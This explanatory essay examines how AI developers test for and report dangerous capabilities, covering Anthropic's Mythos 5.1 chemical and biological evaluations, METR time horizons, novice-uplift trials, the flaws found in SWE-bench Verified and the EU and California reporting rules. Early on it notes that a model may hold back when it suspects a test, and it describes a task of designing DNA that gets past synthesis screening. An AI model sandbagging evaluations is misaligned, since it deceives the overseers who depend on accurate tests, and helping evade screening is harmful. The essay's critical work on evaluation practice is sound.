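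Refusals are the most obvious obstacle. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will fail a virology test even if it knows the answers, so Anthropic ran several Mythos 5.1 tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. A model may also hold back if it suspects it is being tested.

### Tries, tools and effort

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model studies a set of RNA sequences with known scores, predicts the scores of others and designs new sequences that should score highly. The biotech company Dyno Therapeutics has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in biology and machine learning. Anthropic set two cut-offs for the model's average result, one at the 75th percentile of the human results and the other at the best human result.

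Across eight attempts, Mythos 5.1's average prediction score beat the 90th percentile but not the best person, although one attempt did beat the best person. Anthropic's rule counts the average, so the model fails the higher mark for prediction. It would pass if the best attempt counted. The average is the better guide to what a user gets from a single request, but an attacker could make eight requests and keep the best result, provided they could tell which one it was.

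The people had two to three hours for the task. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Anthropic then gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. Those later scores can't be compared with the human scores, because the people saw no earlier attempts, but the conditions were closer to those of a determined team with weeks to work.

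The way a company sets up a test can change how its models rank. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions, many with images. Anthropic updated its version of the test so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings.

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not reported | 0.58 |

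Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 is slightly below Opus 5's score on the old version and slightly above its score on the new one. Anthropic does not think these differences matter for the risk, which is reasonable when they are so small. But the choice of version changes which model looks better at virology.

### The comparison group and the pass mark

Anthropic's cut-off for the virology test is 0.221, the average score of human experts. Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times that. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also scored far above the cut-off, so passing it no longer distinguishes between recent models.

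In the RNA test, the higher mark is the best human score, which depends on how many people Dyno recruited. The best of 570 people would probably score higher than the best of 57, so a larger comparison group would make the model look less capable. The 75th percentile doesn't tend to rise with the size of the group.

The human comparison is sometimes a rating, as when Anthropic asked experts to score Mythos 5.1's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemists gave it a 3 (comparable to a knowledgeable specialist) and a third gave it a 0, so the median is 3 and the mean is 2. With so few raters, swapping one expert for another could change the result more than testing a different model would.

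The choice of cut-off also matters in two long virology tasks. Anthropic counts any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Only one of those scores would have been notable with a cut-off of 0.85, and neither with 0.90.

The other test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. To reach even the "low concern" mark, a model must meet all five criteria for all ten of the pathogens tested. Mythos 5.1 did so for only one. But an attacker might need only one, and the model would have reached the mark if it had been set there. However, the automatic grader can approve designs that would not work and reject some that would. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

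Anthropic sets these thresholds itself and can change them. Its August risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological or chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as finding that the old one was vague, but a reader who sees "below the threshold" in two successive reports needs to know whether the threshold changed between them.

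Outside evaluators provide a limited check on this. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran a few tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed it off. The same terms applied to Mythos 5.2, which METR (2026) judged a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

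### When a company cannot rule a capability out

Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has CB-1 capabilities. It therefore treated Mythos 5.1 as if it had them and applied the matching protections, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and limits on who can get exemptions. It made the same decision about Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Treating an uncertain model this way is right if a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm.

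For CB-2, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, though it added some of the stricter safeguards anyway. It based the decision largely on experts' reports that the model produced few new ideas, presented over-optimistic plans and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

One exercise suggested the opposite. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists had largely closed the gap in expertise, but stresses that specialists still noticed technical problems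 the model had missed. Five teams are too few to show how large that remaining advantage is.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether beginners with a chatbot can do the laboratory work, which none of the tests above measures. The trial had 153 participants in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One group could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, while the other had only the internet. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

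Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical single task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models could have made success about a quarter less likely, or more than two and a half times as likely.

The difference was not statistically significant, but as with the British laboratory's tests for bias, that doesn't show the models had no effect. By the standard formula, a trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the models more than tripled the rate of completing the whole workflow. A developer who needs to rule out a doubling can't do so with these results. The results also apply only to models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than today's.

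The benefit was much clearer on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study had only 57 participants. Ten had no science background and answered questions over two months. The other 47 had scientific training and programming experience, and mostly did one longer task each.

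The two results are compatible because a chatbot can answer a question about cell culture, but a novice still has to keep the cells alive. A company that cited only the computer study would make its model look more dangerous than the laboratory trial suggests. Citing only the laboratory trial could lead readers to take a result that was not statistically significant as proof that the model gave no help.

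### The 50% inside "27 hours"

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. Developers and evaluators watch this number because a model that can do long stretches of AI research could speed up the development of more dangerous models.

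A model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, which doesn't mean it can work by itself for that long. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

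METR also gives a horizon for 80% success, which is much shorter. For GPT-5, released in 2025, the two were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons give a *β* of about 0.8. The table extends that curve to other success rates, and shows what a 27-hour horizon would mean for a model with a curve of the same shape.

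| Success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 hours | 148 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 5 hours |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |

Only the 50% figures and GPT-5's 25 minutes come from METR. The other figures are rough, and if the newer model's success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, its 80% horizon would be shorter than five hours. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

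An employer who wants to leave a model unsupervised should look at the bottom rows, while someone worried about misuse should look at the top row, because a model that fails four times in five may still be good enough for an attacker who can tell when it has succeeded.

Repeated attempts help less than one might expect, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could therefore raise its success rate from about half of these tasks to only about two-thirds.

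The horizon is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's older collection had so few long tasks that METR warned readers not to trust any value above 16 hours. This is one reason METR needed harder tasks.

The human times make the horizons more uncertain. METR usually averages the successful human attempts and ignores the failed ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of progress was much more stable, with the horizons' doubling time changing by less than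 10% in every version of the analysis.

Critics also object to the choice of tasks. METR uses self-contained problems that a computer can mark, and says that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with data from OpenAI and Google on their own everyday work. For the same models, the benchmark estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark figures are converted from another index, not measured by METR, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, which supports METR's warning that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do an employee's eight-hour day.

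### When the answer key is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. Automatic tests check whether a model's solution works. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024, partly to measure dangerous capabilities under its safety framework. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the scores.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests rejected correct solutions over details the problem had not specified, such as a function's name. In 26, the tests checked for features the problem had not requested.

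The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, which would be 297 of the 500. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set. OpenAI had chosen to audit problems that models tended to fail, which are the most likely to have bad tests. Applying the Delhi prison check to all 2,873 matches is the same kind of error.

If nobody could solve the 82 flawed problems honestly, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so the slow progress of the previous six months may have been due more to flaws in the tests than to limits in the models. This is the more worrying kind of error in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a wrong answer key makes a capable model look weaker than it is.

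OpenAI also found an error that raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score, apparently because it had seen the software or its release notes during training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. Bad tests can therefore lower a score while memorised answers raise it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

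OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it for flaws too.

### What the reporting rules require

The most detailed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), covers chemical and biological tests. It lists 28 things that a developer should report, in six categories, and gives examples of good practice. The standard is voluntary, and McCaslin and colleagues called it version 1 and expected to revise it as the science improved.

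The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is broader and has more force. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the Act. The Commission has been able to demand information or order a model's recall since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

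The table compares the two with what Anthropic published about Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological tests.

| | STREAM | EU code | Mythos 5.1 system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | State what result would indicate the capability | Define measurable risk levels, including one the model has not reached | Pass marks for the automated tests |
| Uncertainty | Give the range of results and the number of runs | Leave a safety margin, including for weak elicitation | Error bars or single runs in charts, few ranges in the text |
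| Elicitation | Describe the methods, tools and safeguards | Use at least state-of-the-art methods that match what attackers could do | Time and token budgets for some tests |
| Test material | Give an example question and answer | Give the regulator samples of inputs and outputs | Descriptions of the tasks |

The EU code is stricter than STREAM about how a company tests its models, but less strict about what the company tells the public. Under the code, the regulator gets the full report, and the company has to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore comply fully without telling the public how many attempts it gave a model.

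California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It does not require them to report an error margin or a token budget.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM standard. Each report included useful details that the others left out, but all three were weak on examples of test material and on a full list of elicitation conditions. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the gaps reflect normal practice at the time, not a refusal to comply.

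Elicitation matters most when a company reports that a model failed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the EU code's requirement with the reports of eight companies. It notes that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic varied the amount of computing in its cyber tests and reported some biology results as the best of five attempts. Without such details, a reader can't tell whether a model lacks a skill or had too little time to show it.

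### Why companies withhold detail

Companies have some good reasons for leaving details out. A sample question about making a pathogen, or an exact account of where a model's advice was right, could help someone who wants to cause harm. For this reason, the laboratory trial's organisers asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to approve publication.

Publishing a test's questions can also ruin it. SWE-bench Verified lost its value partly because its problems and solutions were public, and OpenAI now recommends that evaluators write their questions privately or protect them with passwords. Dyno's RNA sequences are unpublished, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

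Commercial secrecy is harder to assess from outside. Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed the threshold for automated AI research partly by checking whether they have doubled the pace of its own progress. It says they have not, but it has removed many of the measurements from the public version of its risk report because it considers them sensitive. Naam writes that Anthropic also made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a review of the same question, and calls this irresponsible for a company that expects to reach the threshold soon. The measurements could well help competitors, but readers would need them to check Anthropic's claim.

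The EU code lets companies remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The California law allows similar cuts, but the company must describe the kind of information it removed and justify removing it. The danger of misuse and the risk of spoiling a test don't justify hiding the number of attempts, the token budget or the margin of error, because an attacker or a future model could learn nothing about the questions from these figures.
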